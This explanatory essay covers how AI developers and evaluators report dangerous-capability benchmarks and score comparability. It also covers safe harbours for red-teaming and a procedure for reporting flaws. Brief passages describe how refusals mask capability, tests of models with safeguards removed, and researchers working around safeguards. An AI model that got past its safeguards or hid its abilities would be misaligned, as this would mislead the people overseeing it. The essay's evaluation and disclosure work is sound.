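The 28 criteria fall into six groups. Meeting a criterion's minimum earns half a point, and also providing its further details earns a full point. The table gives one example from each group.

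| Group | Criteria | Example of a minimum | What full credit adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which ability the test measures, and what kind of misuse it relates to | Why the test is a suitable measure |
| Construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions the model answered | If it answered only some, how the testers chose them |
| Elicitation | 3 | How the testers prompted the model, and which tools it had | Time limits, settings and, if possible, sample prompts |
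| Performance | 3 | A margin of error for the score | The number of runs |
| Baseline | 5 | How many people took the test for comparison, and their qualifications | How the testers recruited them |
| Interpretation | 5 | Some indication of how long staff had to consider the results before release | A rough figure |

A report that misses a criterion's minimum requirements scores zero on it, even if it gives further details. For example, giving the number of runs without a margin of error earns no credit. The information also has to be in the report itself. If a company leaves out the human scores for a public benchmark, it gets no credit for them, even though readers could look them up. This is a little harsh, but a reader who has to gather the evidence from five documents will probably miss some of it.

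Under the criteria on threats, developers should state which danger a test relates to, because its score means little otherwise. A test of textbook knowledge, for example, is weak evidence about whether a beginner could manage laboratory work. Developers should also say which scores would settle whether a model has the dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. In the checklist's example, science students score 60% on a multiple-choice test that is easier than real laboratory work. A model that scores below 60% very probably lacks the ability, while one that scores above 60% may or may not have it and needs harder tests. The report should also include a sample question, with any dangerous details blacked out, so that readers can judge the difficulty.

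Readers need to know the number of questions, because luck affects scores more on a short test. They also need to know who wrote the answer key and who checked it, because errors in the key can lower the score of a model that answers correctly. If people mark written answers, the report should give their qualifications, how often they agreed, and whether they knew which answers came from a model. If another model marks the answers, the report should name it, because models tend to give higher marks to answers from their own family. Readers also need to know whether anyone compared that model's marks with an expert's.

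The checklist covers elicitation because testers who don't try hard enough to get the best out of a model will underestimate it. Refusals cause a similar problem. In April 2026, SecureBio compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with other models on a set of molecular-biology questions. Claude Opus 4 had refused more than half of them but did better than GPT-5.5 on those it answered. Someone who saw only a total that counted refusals as wrong answers would think Opus 4 was the weaker model and underestimate what it could do for a person who got around the refusals. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests on versions of a model with and without its trained refusals. On one task, the version meant for release refused outright, while the version without trained refusals set a new record.

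STREAM suggests reporting the best performance score as well as the average, because a single dangerous answer may be all an attacker needs. Developers should also report any runs under other conditions, such as with fewer safeguards, or state that there were none. This makes it harder to publish only the reassuring results.

Without a human baseline, nobody can say whether a model's score of 60% is typical of a student or a professor. The people tested for the baseline need enough time, suitable tools and a reason to try. If experts rush through the questions, they will score badly and the model will look more dangerous than it is. A developer that makes no comparison with people should explain why and offer another point of comparison. Its own previous model is a poor choice, because small gains from one model to the next can add up to a dangerous capability.

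Under the interpretation criteria, developers should state what they concluded, which evidence counted most, and what results would have changed their conclusion. A company that omits the last of these can explain away almost any score. Developers should also predict how much better the model might do within three to six months, as people find new ways of using it. Finally, they should disclose how long the safety team had to consider the results and whether there were notable disagreements. Requiring this is useful because few companies would volunteer that their staff had only a couple of days.

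### Three reports against the checklist

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate the checklist. For most of the tests, two of the researchers graded independently and wrote down their reasons. The three researchers then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary, and sent the results to the companies for comment. Only one person initially graded the Gemini report, for lack of time.

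They gave their totals out of 23 criteria, although the checklist has 28. They didn't explain the difference, but it probably arises because some of the criteria are alternatives. Three apply only if people mark the answers, and another three only if a model does. Three apply only if the developer compares the model with people, and two only if it doesn't. So the most that can apply to a single test is:

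28 − 3 (the unused marking method) − 2 (no human comparison) = 23

For each criterion, the researchers took the highest grade that any of the three reports had earned on any test. A report combining the best parts of all three would have fully met eight of the 23 criteria, partly met another eight, and missed the other seven. STREAM's designers consider a report adequate for outside scrutiny only if it fully meets every criterion that applies.

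The real reports did worse than this composite. OpenAI's at least partly met 11 criteria for one test and eight for another. Anthropic's met at most 11 for any test, and Google's at most five.

Some of the gaps would have been easy to fill. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it was better than them but not whether it was good enough to worry about. Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts to Google's chart. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The researchers acknowledged that one comparison was unfair to the experts, who had taken a harder version of the test. Still, the human scores would have made Google's chart much more informative.

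The missing items included sample questions, full details of elicitation, and a clear statement of what results would have changed the company's conclusion. Anthropic's report, for instance, described a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons. Without a sample, readers couldn't tell whether the questions required planning or only recalling facts, and the same score would be much more worrying if they required planning.

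All three researchers had helped design STREAM, so they were grading companies against their own idea of a good report. Reed and colleagues conceded that reasonable people could disagree with some of the grades, but they published their reasons for each one in a spreadsheet, so anyone can check them. A bigger limitation is that they looked at only three reports from one spring. They chose companies that already disclosed more than most, so the rest of the industry was probably worse at the time. Reports have become much longer since then, and it's impossible to tell from these grades whether the extra pages cover the missing items.

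### How the answer format hid an improvement

The study's clearest example concerns the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio designed to measure practical knowledge of laboratory work with viruses. OpenAI's report used a version with one correct answer per question. SecureBio later tested the same two models on the version it recommends, in which the model must select every correct answer.

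| Version of the test | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the one correct answer | 59% | 59% |
| Identify all the correct answers | 35% | 44% |

o3 scored nine points higher than its predecessor on the harder version of the test, but a reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that it had not improved on this subject.

An invented example shows how a harder format can bring out a difference. Suppose every question lists five statements, and the model has to judge all five correctly to score. If it is right about each statement 81% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets this share of the questions right:

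0.81 × 0.81 × 0.81 × 0.81 × 0.81 ≈ 35%

If a model's accuracy per statement rises from 81% to 85%, its score on questions that require judging all five statements correctly rises from 0.81⁵ ≈ 35% to 0.85⁵ ≈ 44%. Guessing also helps much less on these questions. A model that guesses at random has a one in 32 chance of judging all five statements correctly, compared with a one in five chance of picking the single correct answer from five options.

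Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have been saturated, meaning neither model could score much higher. But OpenAI gave no margin of error, and on a test of roughly this size (the final edition has 322 questions), two models could tie despite a real difference of several points. OpenAI also used an early edition with slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole discrepancy.

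OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommendation, because SecureBio published it after the o3 report. But OpenAI stated which format it had used, which let others work out later what had gone wrong. In the same report, OpenAI clearly explained how it had changed another test from multiple choice to written answers.

Models still get different scores on the harder version. SecureBio reported 52.0% for GPT-5.5, which was better than every human expert who had taken the test, and in June 2026 it reported about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It specified that GPT-5.6 Sol was tested without OpenAI's Codex software, a detail that STREAM's elicitation criteria would require it to report.

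### What version 1 leaves out

Companies also use evidence other than benchmarks, which version 1 was not meant to cover. In an uplift study, for example, people attempt a task with and without a model's help, which tests the real concern more directly than a quiz does. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes standards for these studies. It argues that missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm, so a study should have enough participants to detect the smallest worrying effect 95% of the time. It also recommends that researchers record their plans in advance with a national AI institute. That would help with STREAM's question about what would have changed the developer's mind, since the institute would have the answer before the results came in.

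Safeguards are another gap, because nobody has an agreed way to judge whether they work. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a later report from GovAI, makes seven recommendations to address this. As models become more capable, developers will rely more on safeguards and less on the argument that the model couldn't help with misuse, so evaluating safeguards may soon matter more than the benchmarks.

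STREAM's designers expected to update it, but no second version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. So far it has mostly influenced other proposals, such as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which cites it.

### Openness and security

A detailed report on testing a model for weapons-related capabilities could itself help someone build a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had already tried to work out what is safe to publish. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) divides the information by who should see it.

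| Tier | Who sees it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | The question the test addresses, its general method, the models tested, a redacted sample question, the main findings and the limitations |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers and other developers, for example | Full descriptions of the threats, detailed methods and interpretation, and details of elicitation |
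| Private | The developer and, where appropriate, government agencies or others who need it | Specific weaknesses in a model, biological training data and private test sets |

These tiers weaken the case for leaving out sample questions on security grounds. The companies' own industry group had recommended publishing one with the hazardous parts removed, and OpenAI had published a redacted example in 2024. All three reports that Reed and colleagues graded came out within about three and a half months of the group's recommendation, and none included a sample question.

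Elicitation is harder to report because outsiders need the details to judge whether the testers tried hard enough, but the same details could teach an attacker how to get more out of the model. The Frontier Model Forum noted that many experts wanted these details to be public, but there wasn't enough agreement to put them in the public tier. It suggested publishing the number of hours spent, or general principles such as the use of tools. Hours are a crude measure, since a team can waste a lot of them, but publishing them would at least show if a developer had barely tried.

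The tiers also depend on the results. If a model crosses a danger threshold, the developer may publish little beyond its overall level of risk. This is sensible for security, but readers of a thin report can't tell whether the developer found something alarming or just didn't write much. Some experts wanted more openness whenever a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. That seems right, because the company has less to hide if the claim is true, and outsiders need a chance to find out if it isn't.

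Under STREAM, a report can omit sensitive details without losing points if the developer says it has shared them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body publicly attests to them. The public then has to trust the outside body instead of the company, which is an improvement only if that body is free to report bad news.

SecureBio has published rules that address this. Under them, it removes hazardous information and trade secrets from its reports and says whether the omissions affect its conclusions, but developers may not make it remove unfavourable findings. It also publishes its own reports where it can, so that a company can't quote it out of context. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 has separate sections on biological tests by SecureBio and by CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI.

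The value of an attestation still depends on how much access the evaluator had. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for about a week and said that it had not systematically tested whether people could get around the safeguards. Omitting that limitation would have made the attestation seem considerably more reassuring.

### Making secrecy cost something

Under both STREAM and the Forum's tiers, a company can withhold evidence and still announce that its model is safe. In May 2026, a group at Oxford proposed changing this at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the conference limit what authors may claim according to how much they let others check.

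Their proposal covers claims that an advanced model is safe enough, not plain reports of a score. Authors would list every such claim in an inventory that follows STREAM, with the model version tested and the test conditions. Each claim would go into one of three categories. If the authors publish everything needed to repeat the test, they can make the claim at full strength. If publication would be dangerous, independent reviewers can examine the material in confidence, and the authors can make a strong but qualified claim. If nobody outside can see the evidence, the authors may mention the claim as background but can't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

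The paper gives an invented example of an article about training a model to refuse dangerous requests. The article could freely report how the model did on a public test, but its claim about 2,400 confidential prompts would need a private review. It could also mention that 90 days of monitoring found no escalation of incidents, but could not present this as a reason to release the model.

Vishwarupe and colleagues would begin with five questions on the form that authors already fill in. In the second year, a panel of five to seven academics and staff from government AI institutes would review at most five papers per conference. Panel members could not review a paper if they had worked with its authors in the previous five years. Labels on accepted papers would start in the third year, as would penalties ranging from a request for revision to rejection without review.

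The rules would also cover a paper about a small model if it reported any test of a dangerous capability, whatever the authors concluded from the test. This was meant to stop authors from avoiding the rules by training a model just under the size limit or leaving out the word "safe".

The main weakness is that the rule applies to conference papers, while companies usually announce that a new model is safe in their own reports on release day, without waiting months for a conference's review. The rule would not have applied to any of the three reports that Reed and colleagues graded. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the legitimacy of peer review, which is true for their research papers but much less clearly true for product launches. The pool of qualified reviewers is also small, and some of them have ties to the companies.

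But the principle could work outside conferences without a panel. A company that won't show its evidence even to a confidential reviewer could still write in its model report that it had tested the model for biological risks, but it couldn't offer that test as proof that the model was below the danger threshold.

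## Making test scores comparable: Evaluation Cards

Two scores with the same benchmark name may come from different tests. In 2023, Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 in one place and 48.8 in another on MMLU, a set of academic multiple-choice questions. Researchers at Hugging Face traced the gap to different harnesses, the software that puts questions to a model and marks its answers. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, gaps of up to 20 points between supposedly identical tests are not uncommon.

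The scoring rule can also differ while the name stays the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better, and researchers use it to check how much a model loses when they compress it. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, calculated it for a small Llama 2 model in two common ways:

e^(total prediction error ÷ number of tokens) = 5.47

e^(total prediction error ÷ number of words) = 8.79

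The model's predictions were the same both times, and the second figure is higher only because a text has fewer words than tokens. Someone who found 5.47 for the original model in one paper and 8.79 for a compressed version in another might wrongly conclude that compression had made the model much worse.

In June 2026 the EvalEval Coalition introduced a tool to sort out such confusions. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a website that collects published scores, files each under exactly what the tester measured, and shows readers which facts are missing.

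### A shared record for results

Most of the scores come from Every Eval Ever, a public database that the coalition launched in February 2026. Each record covers one test run and includes who ran the test, whether they work for the model's developer, which model they tested and through which service, what settings they used, and how to read the score. Guidance on reading the score is useful because 0.31 is a good result on some toxicity tests but a poor one on a coding test. Contributors can also attach every question and answer.

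Batzner and colleagues wrote software that converts the output of three popular harnesses, including HELM's, into this format. They let contributors leave most fields blank because a strict standard would have excluded most existing results. If two records conflict, the database keeps both. By 4 May 2026, it held more than 200,000 results, which had arrived in 31 formats. IBM Research estimates that reproducing them would cost up to $370,000, excluding the most expensive kinds of test.

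The question-by-question records can show why two scores differ. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 of HELM's benchmarks on three models and compared their results with the official ones. On one benchmark, the same recipe selected different questions because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows. On another, the official answers from the model Pythia were blank and scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores. On a third, about 92% of the individual scores matched, and chance probably explains the mismatches. HELM publishes far more detail than most testers, so other testers' results are unlikely to be easier to reproduce.

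### Five levels and four signals

Evaluation Cards replace the usual "model, benchmark, score" format with a path through five levels. The paper's example is the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a collection of competition math problems.

| Level | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A set of benchmarks that someone publishes together | The testing firm Artificial Analysis's set |
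| Benchmark | One test with its own questions and marking | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of that test | Advanced maths |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

The path shows that the claim rests on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems, rather than the whole collection, but some ambiguity remains. Three organisations had published MATH-500 scores for GPT-5, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. The highest came from Artificial Analysis, whose score in the example is 99.4%. The firm's two scores may come from different settings of GPT-5, which the path can't show because it has no level for settings.

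The site then adds four signals, which Reuel and colleagues based on a review of 52 papers and on interviews with testers and policy staff.

| Signal | What a reader learns | How the site works it out |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether basic settings for a rerun are missing | It looks for the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and the limit on answer length |
| Completeness | How much documentation the benchmark has | It averages 28 fields, such as the benchmark's purpose and known limitations |
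| Provenance | Who reported the score | It separates developers from outsiders and checks whether anyone else has reported the same result |
| Comparability | Whether published scores disagree | It flags a gap of more than 5% of the metric's scale |

For tests of agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps), the first signal also requires the harness, the test plan and the limits on the agent. In the completeness score, a field with four parts gets 0.5 if two are filled in.

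Researchers can see which settings are missing, while other readers get a plain sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The site gives no grades, to make it harder for developers to present good documentation as evidence of safety.

### What the audit found

Reuel and colleagues applied the signals to 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They report 101,843 results in their abstract and 101,955 in their main text. The percentages below come from the main text, which describes the site as of 4 June 2026.

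At least one basic setting (temperature or answer length) was missing for 96.5% of results. This figure partly understates the problem, because rerunning a test also requires at least the prompt. The EvalEval Coalition now asks developers to report more details, including the harness version, how much reasoning the model could do and how many attempts it had.

But the figure measures what reached the database, which is less than what testers published. One of the paper's sample records comes from a HELM leaderboard. It lists the software version as "unknown" and, as printed, contains neither of the two settings, although Stanford publishes HELM's prompts and answers. Whoever copied the leaderboard recorded the scores and omitted the rest. Reuel and colleagues argue that the gaps are in the public record itself and would persist on any site using the same sources. That is true of the leaderboard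 pages they copied, but the missing settings may be on a page linked from them.

The same problem affects their comparison of developers with outsiders. Both groups had reported results for 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark. The outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none. Developers may well be less forthcoming, but outsiders are also more likely to submit a harness log, which includes the settings automatically. A developer's score often comes from a table in a blog post.

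The second headline figure, that the median benchmark's documentation was 10.7% complete, is even easier to misread. That is three of 28 fields, and most of the fields depend on a separate card that software writes about each benchmark. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had such a card, so the median benchmark didn't have one. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, documentation was 93% complete for those with a card and 11% for the others. The median therefore mostly reflects how many benchmarks the software had covered, and is weak evidence of how well the designers of a typical benchmark documented their work.

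The third finding is more robust. For 98.2% of the 49,865 pairings of a model and a benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Some of this is also due to the database, which doesn't contain everything published. The site can miss a second report if its software doesn't match two names for the same benchmark. When the researchers checked a sample of 200 benchmark names, the software had identified 77.4% correctly, compared with 98.3% for models. But even if the true share were 90%, readers would have to trust a single organisation for most scores.

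Results that only the developer had reported were most common for tests of agents (15.1%) and rare for safety tests (0.8%). The safety figure covers only tests for which someone published a score, so it doesn't mean that outsiders check safety thoroughly.

### How large a disagreement is real?

When several parties did report a score, they often seemed to disagree, though the paper's two figures for how often are very different. Scores diverged by more than the 5% threshold in 7.2% of the pairings with several reporters (about 65 cases). They diverged in 51.9% of the groups of scores in which several organisations had used the same metric (94 of 181). The first figure is probably low because many pairings had no scores on a shared metric to compare. The second is a fairer measure of disagreement, but it is based on a small and unusual set of results.

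Both depend on the threshold, which for a percentage score is five points whatever the length of the test. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores sampling error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas needed to check how much this matters. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the standard error of its score is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

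For the difference between two separate runs, the two errors combine:

standard error of the difference = √(error 1² + error 2²)

About 95% of chance differences are smaller than 1.96 times this amount. Suppose the same model takes a 200-question test twice, each time with a fresh set of questions, and its true accuracy is 80%:

standard error of each run = √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200) ≈ 2.8 points

standard error of the difference = √(2.8² + 2.8²) ≈ 4.0 points

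1.96 × 4.0 ≈ 7.8 points

So the two scores can easily differ by 8 points even when the model and the test are unchanged. With 2,000 questions, the same calculation gives about 2.5 points.

| Number of questions | Difference that chance can produce | How often chance alone triggers the 5-point flag |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | About 8 points | About one time in five |
| 2,000 | About 2.5 points | Less than one time in 10,000 |

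The threshold is therefore too strict for short tests and too lenient for long ones, where the site would ignore a four-point difference that is almost certainly real. It is also lenient near the top of the scale. A model that scores 95% makes five times as many mistakes as one that scores 99%, but the site would treat the two scores as agreeing.

In practice, two organisations usually run the same 200 questions, so chance matters less. A model that always gets the same 160 right will score 80% every time. The 8-point figure applies to the extreme case, in which the model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly.

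Chance can't explain the largest gaps. GPT-5's two MATH-500 scores differ by 14 points, while the formula allows a difference of about 3. On another benchmark, MMLU-Pro, one organisation reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and another reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, which is often wrong. MGSM's 2,500 questions, for example, are 250 maths problems in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in German. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, it tripled. The formula is also unreliable for short tests, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) advise against using it with fewer than a few hundred questions. The figure of 8 points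 for a 200-question test is therefore only a rough guide.

A better flag would compare each disagreement with its margin of error. Calculating that margin requires the number of questions, which the 31 formats in Every Eval Ever supply for an average of only 30% of results. A developer could add this number to a table of scores in a few minutes.

### Two rival forms

Two other groups proposed reporting forms in late 2025. One of these forms, EvalCards, is easily confused with Evaluation Cards, but their only connection is one researcher who worked on both.

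| | Evaluation Cards | EvalCards | Eval Factsheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it describes | Published scores and where they came from | One model's results | One test and how it works |
| Who fills it in | Mostly software | The model's developer | Mainly the test's designers |
| Main strength | Covers thousands of models | Fits on about a page | Explains what a score means |
| Main weakness | Inherits gaps and errors from its sources | Depends on developers' willingness | Contains no results for any model |

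Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, reviewed 68 papers on how people report evaluations and designed a short form around the problems they found. On the form, the developer lists the languages it tested, then gives each score with its benchmark, metric and style of prompt. The form has separate sections for safety tests and for risk assessments by outsiders.

To see what was publicly available, the researchers filled in the form for three models. For Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, they found scores on 13 benchmarks but could not determine the metric or prompt style for any of them. Google listed the languages the model was trained to work in but did not make clear whether it had tested the model in them. The safety section stayed empty, although Google's announcement mentioned an internal safety review. Alibaba advertised that a small Qwen model was trained in 119 languages,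 but the researchers could find only 63 in the tests. The fully open model OLMo 2 was better documented, but its makers had combined six safety tests into one average, which hid any weakness in a particular area, such as toxicity. None of the three models had an outside risk assessment to list.

The best argument for a form is that readers notice empty boxes at once and would probably never notice the same gaps in a long report. But researchers filled in these forms after the models' release, so the forms don't show that developers would fill them in. Dhar and colleagues say the form's usefulness still needs testing.

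*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues at Meta, 2025) lists 27 questions for test designers. They cover who made the test and when, what it measures, where the data came from, how the scoring works, and why anyone should trust it. The form asks about purpose because a good test for one purpose can be bad for another. A team improving a model wants quick results and detailed information about errors, while someone deciding whether to release it needs to find rare failures that do serious damage. Bordes and colleagues tried the form on an image-recognition test, a programming test and a test in which a language model judges conversations, and the same questions worked for all three.

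A factsheet would explain what MATH-500 measures but not why GPT-5 has three different scores on it. EvalCards might explain the differences, but only if each tester agreed to write one.

### Official guidance

The American government has drafted advice on the same problem. NIST, the standards agency that includes the government's testing centre, CAISI, released the first public draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2) on 30 January 2026. (The bibliography of *Evaluation Cards* lists it under the title of a different document, about misuse.) NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the practices are voluntary and cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March, but the document still seems to be a draft, since official guidance from July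 cites it as one.

That July guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union. *Best Practice* makes a distinction that is missing from Evaluation Cards. Testers should always mark answers in the same way, but whether they should use the same prompts depends on what they want to know. If the furniture shop wants to know which model works best with its existing instruction, it should give both models that instruction. If it is willing to write a new one for each model, it should look for the best prompt for each and record what it tried. Two testers with these different aims could publish different scores for the same model, and both could be right. Evaluation Cards would flag the disagreement and list any recorded differences in settings,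 but a reader would also need to know each tester's aim.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, written for the same network by Canada's innovation department, ISED, recommends that testers state their purpose, method, model settings, limitations and conflicts of interest. It also recommends a margin of error for almost every score. In its example, a model gets 83 out of 100 questions right, but its true level could be anywhere from 74% to 89%. Miller's formula gives 76% to 90%. ISED seems to have used a method better suited to tests this short.

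ISED also recommends withholding a large proportion of the test questions to limit train-test overlap. This conflicts with reproducibility, because outsiders cannot rerun the test without those questions, even if the tester publishes every setting. ISED proposes that impartial bodies, such as the government institutes, keep the hidden questions and run the tests themselves. This would also provide some of the second opinions that the audit found missing.

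Official advice is least developed for agents, where it is most needed because developers are most often the only ones to report a score. The network's document leaves agents largely to other guidance. In March, researchers at Princeton University raised the subject with NIST in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on their work on how reliably agents perform.

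### Extracting the facts or asking for them

Reuel and colleagues chose automatic extraction because people rarely fill in forms. The many missing model cards on Hugging Face and companies' reluctance to write reports for the 2025 transparency index support this claim. Extraction is also fast. The site rebuilds its whole collection in under 20 minutes on ordinary computers, whereas Dhar and colleagues found that gathering the facts about a single model by hand was time-consuming.

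But software can only find what somebody has published. Not one of the 635 benchmarks had a link to a plan written before the test, and better extraction won't help if no plan exists. Software can also mistake two benchmarks for one and report a disagreement that doesn't exist, or split one benchmark in two and miss a real disagreement. The people who ran the tests would be much less likely to make these mistakes.

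Asking developers for information can reveal facts that were never public, as it did for the 2024 transparency index. But developers may answer a form selectively, and ISED worries that rigid templates encourage gaming.

Neither method is ideal for settings, because the harness already logs them during the test. A tester can convert that log for Every Eval Ever without typing anything in. The EvalEval Coalition's guide to cross-posting results to Hugging Face explains how to put the score on the model's own page, where people choosing a model are more likely to see it, with a link to the full record. Developers that keep their settings private would still have to decide to publish them, but they could no longer cite the paperwork as a reason not to. The form could then cover only what a log can't contain, such as why the testers chose this test, what they left out and who paid them.

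## Letting outsiders test and report flaws: safe harbours and evaluator standards

A developer can publish every setting of a test and still draw too reassuring a conclusion from the results. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report with a section on the danger of AI automating AI research. It let METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, see a private version of the report and a lot of other unpublished data. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of a catastrophe from the models in question was low, but it thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Someone who had only Anthropic's report would not have known that outsiders could be more worried by the same evidence.

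This can happen even when a company is honest, because the company wants to release the model and also picks the tests. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, complained that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

Some outside checks come from evaluators the company invites, and others come from users who notice a problem. Those users need permission to investigate and somewhere to report what they find.

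### The 2022 proposal for a review board

In 2022, outsiders had difficulty getting access to the models at all. Each company set its own rules. Meta gave researchers its OPT model on request, OpenAI sold access to GPT-3, and Google kept its largest models private. In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models* (2022), Percy Liang, Bommasani and two colleagues at CRFM proposed a review board to advise on who should get access to what.

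A developer would first announce which models were available and what research on them it thought most urgent. A researcher would submit a proposal stating the aim, the access needed (to the model, the code or the training data, for instance) and a plan for handling ethical and security risks. The board would review the proposal and make a recommendation, and the developer would decide whether to grant the requested access.

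This would have made the decisions more consistent, and a company would have found it awkward to refuse against the board's advice, though it still could have. The board doesn't seem to have been set up, and it would have been slow for anyone who found a flaw by accident. Within two years the public could use most leading models through a website, and researchers worried more about what companies would do to them for testing those models.

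### A safe harbour for good-faith research

Testing a model's safeguards means trying to get around them. Companies' terms of service usually forbid this, along with producing the harmful content a tester might be trying to elicit. The rules are meant to stop misuse, but a company that sees only the prompts can't easily tell a researcher from someone misusing the model. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that the threat of losing an account or being sued was discouraging useful research.

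Reid Southen, a film artist and one of the paper's authors, had experienced this while testing whether the image generator Midjourney would reproduce frames from well-known films. Midjourney banned him after he posted his first results, and again when he opened a new account.

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two commitments. The first, a legal safe harbour, was a promise not to sue people for good-faith safety research if they followed the company's rules for disclosing what they found. In the United States, this mainly concerned laws against unauthorised access to computers and getting around copyright protection. The second, a technical safe harbour, was a promise not to suspend these researchers' accounts. A company could let a trusted outside body, such as a university, vouch for researchers in advance, or it could offer suspended researchers an appeal with clear criteria and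 an explanation of the decision.

The second commitment matters more in practice than it may seem. Researchers are unlikely to be sued, but an automatic filter can close their accounts in the middle of an experiment, and a promise not to sue would not restore their access.

Several companies already had a legal safe harbour for people who reported security holes, such as a way to steal another user's data. These policies often didn't cover reports that a model gives dangerous advice or treats some customers worse than others. After seeing an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its policy to some research on model safety, though the limits remained unclear. Anthropic and Meta kept the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which gives little reassurance to researchers whose findings would embarrass them.

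Longpre and colleagues asked only for a promise about the company's own conduct, not for immunity from the law, and the promise would protect only people who followed the disclosure rules. This answers the objection that a criminal could claim to be doing research. The technical safe harbour is harder to defend against that objection, because a company has to decide about an account before it knows what the user will do with the answers. Vetting by a university helps, but it leaves out people like Southen who don't work at one.

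Progress since then seems to have been limited. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) still recommended that policymakers and developers introduce "targeted safe harbors" for research and auditing.

### Reporting a flaw, step by step

A researcher with legal protection may still not know where to report a flaw. Software security has had a procedure for this for decades. The finder sends the maker a report in a familiar format, gives the maker some time to fix the problem, and then publishes. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar system for general-purpose AI, with a standard report form and rules of conduct for researchers, programmes at each company to receive reports about any kind of flaw, and a shared way of passing reports to everyone affected.

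Suppose the furniture shop's customer-service manager notices that complaints mentioning a discount code are often filed as orders. She runs 200 old complaints through the model twice, once as written and once with the added line "My discount code was SOFA10." The model misfiles 6 of the original complaints (3%) and 74 of the altered ones (37%). Her report, in a simplified version of the form, might look like this.

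| Field | The manager's entry |
|---|---|
| Reporter | Her name and e-mail address |
| System and version | "Model A", version 3.1, through the developer's paid service |
| Time and session | 4 March, with the session number so that the developer can find its own record |
| Context | The shop's usual instruction, with no other software involved |
| Description | A discount code in a complaint makes the model treat it as an order |
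| Expectation broken | The developer's documentation lists sorting customer e-mails as a suitable use |
| Severity and frequency | Minor, since customers wait longer for a reply; errors rise from 3% to 37% |
| Who is affected | Customers who complain, and any business that sorts e-mails with this model |
| Evidence | Both versions of all 200 e-mails, with names removed, and the instruction |

Since a model has no specification, the reporter fills in the field for the broken expectation by citing something the developer promised or explaining why the behaviour is unacceptable anyway. In the evidence field, one bad example would prove very little, because this model fails about a third of the time, whereas a program with a bug usually fails every time. The reporter is asked for further details if someone has already been harmed or the flaw is a security hole.

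The developer would rerun the 200 e-mails, decide how urgent the problem was, and tell the manager what it intended to do. Publishing a minor flaw like hers immediately would do no harm. If she had found a phrase that switched off the model's safeguards, she should give the developer time to fix it before publishing.

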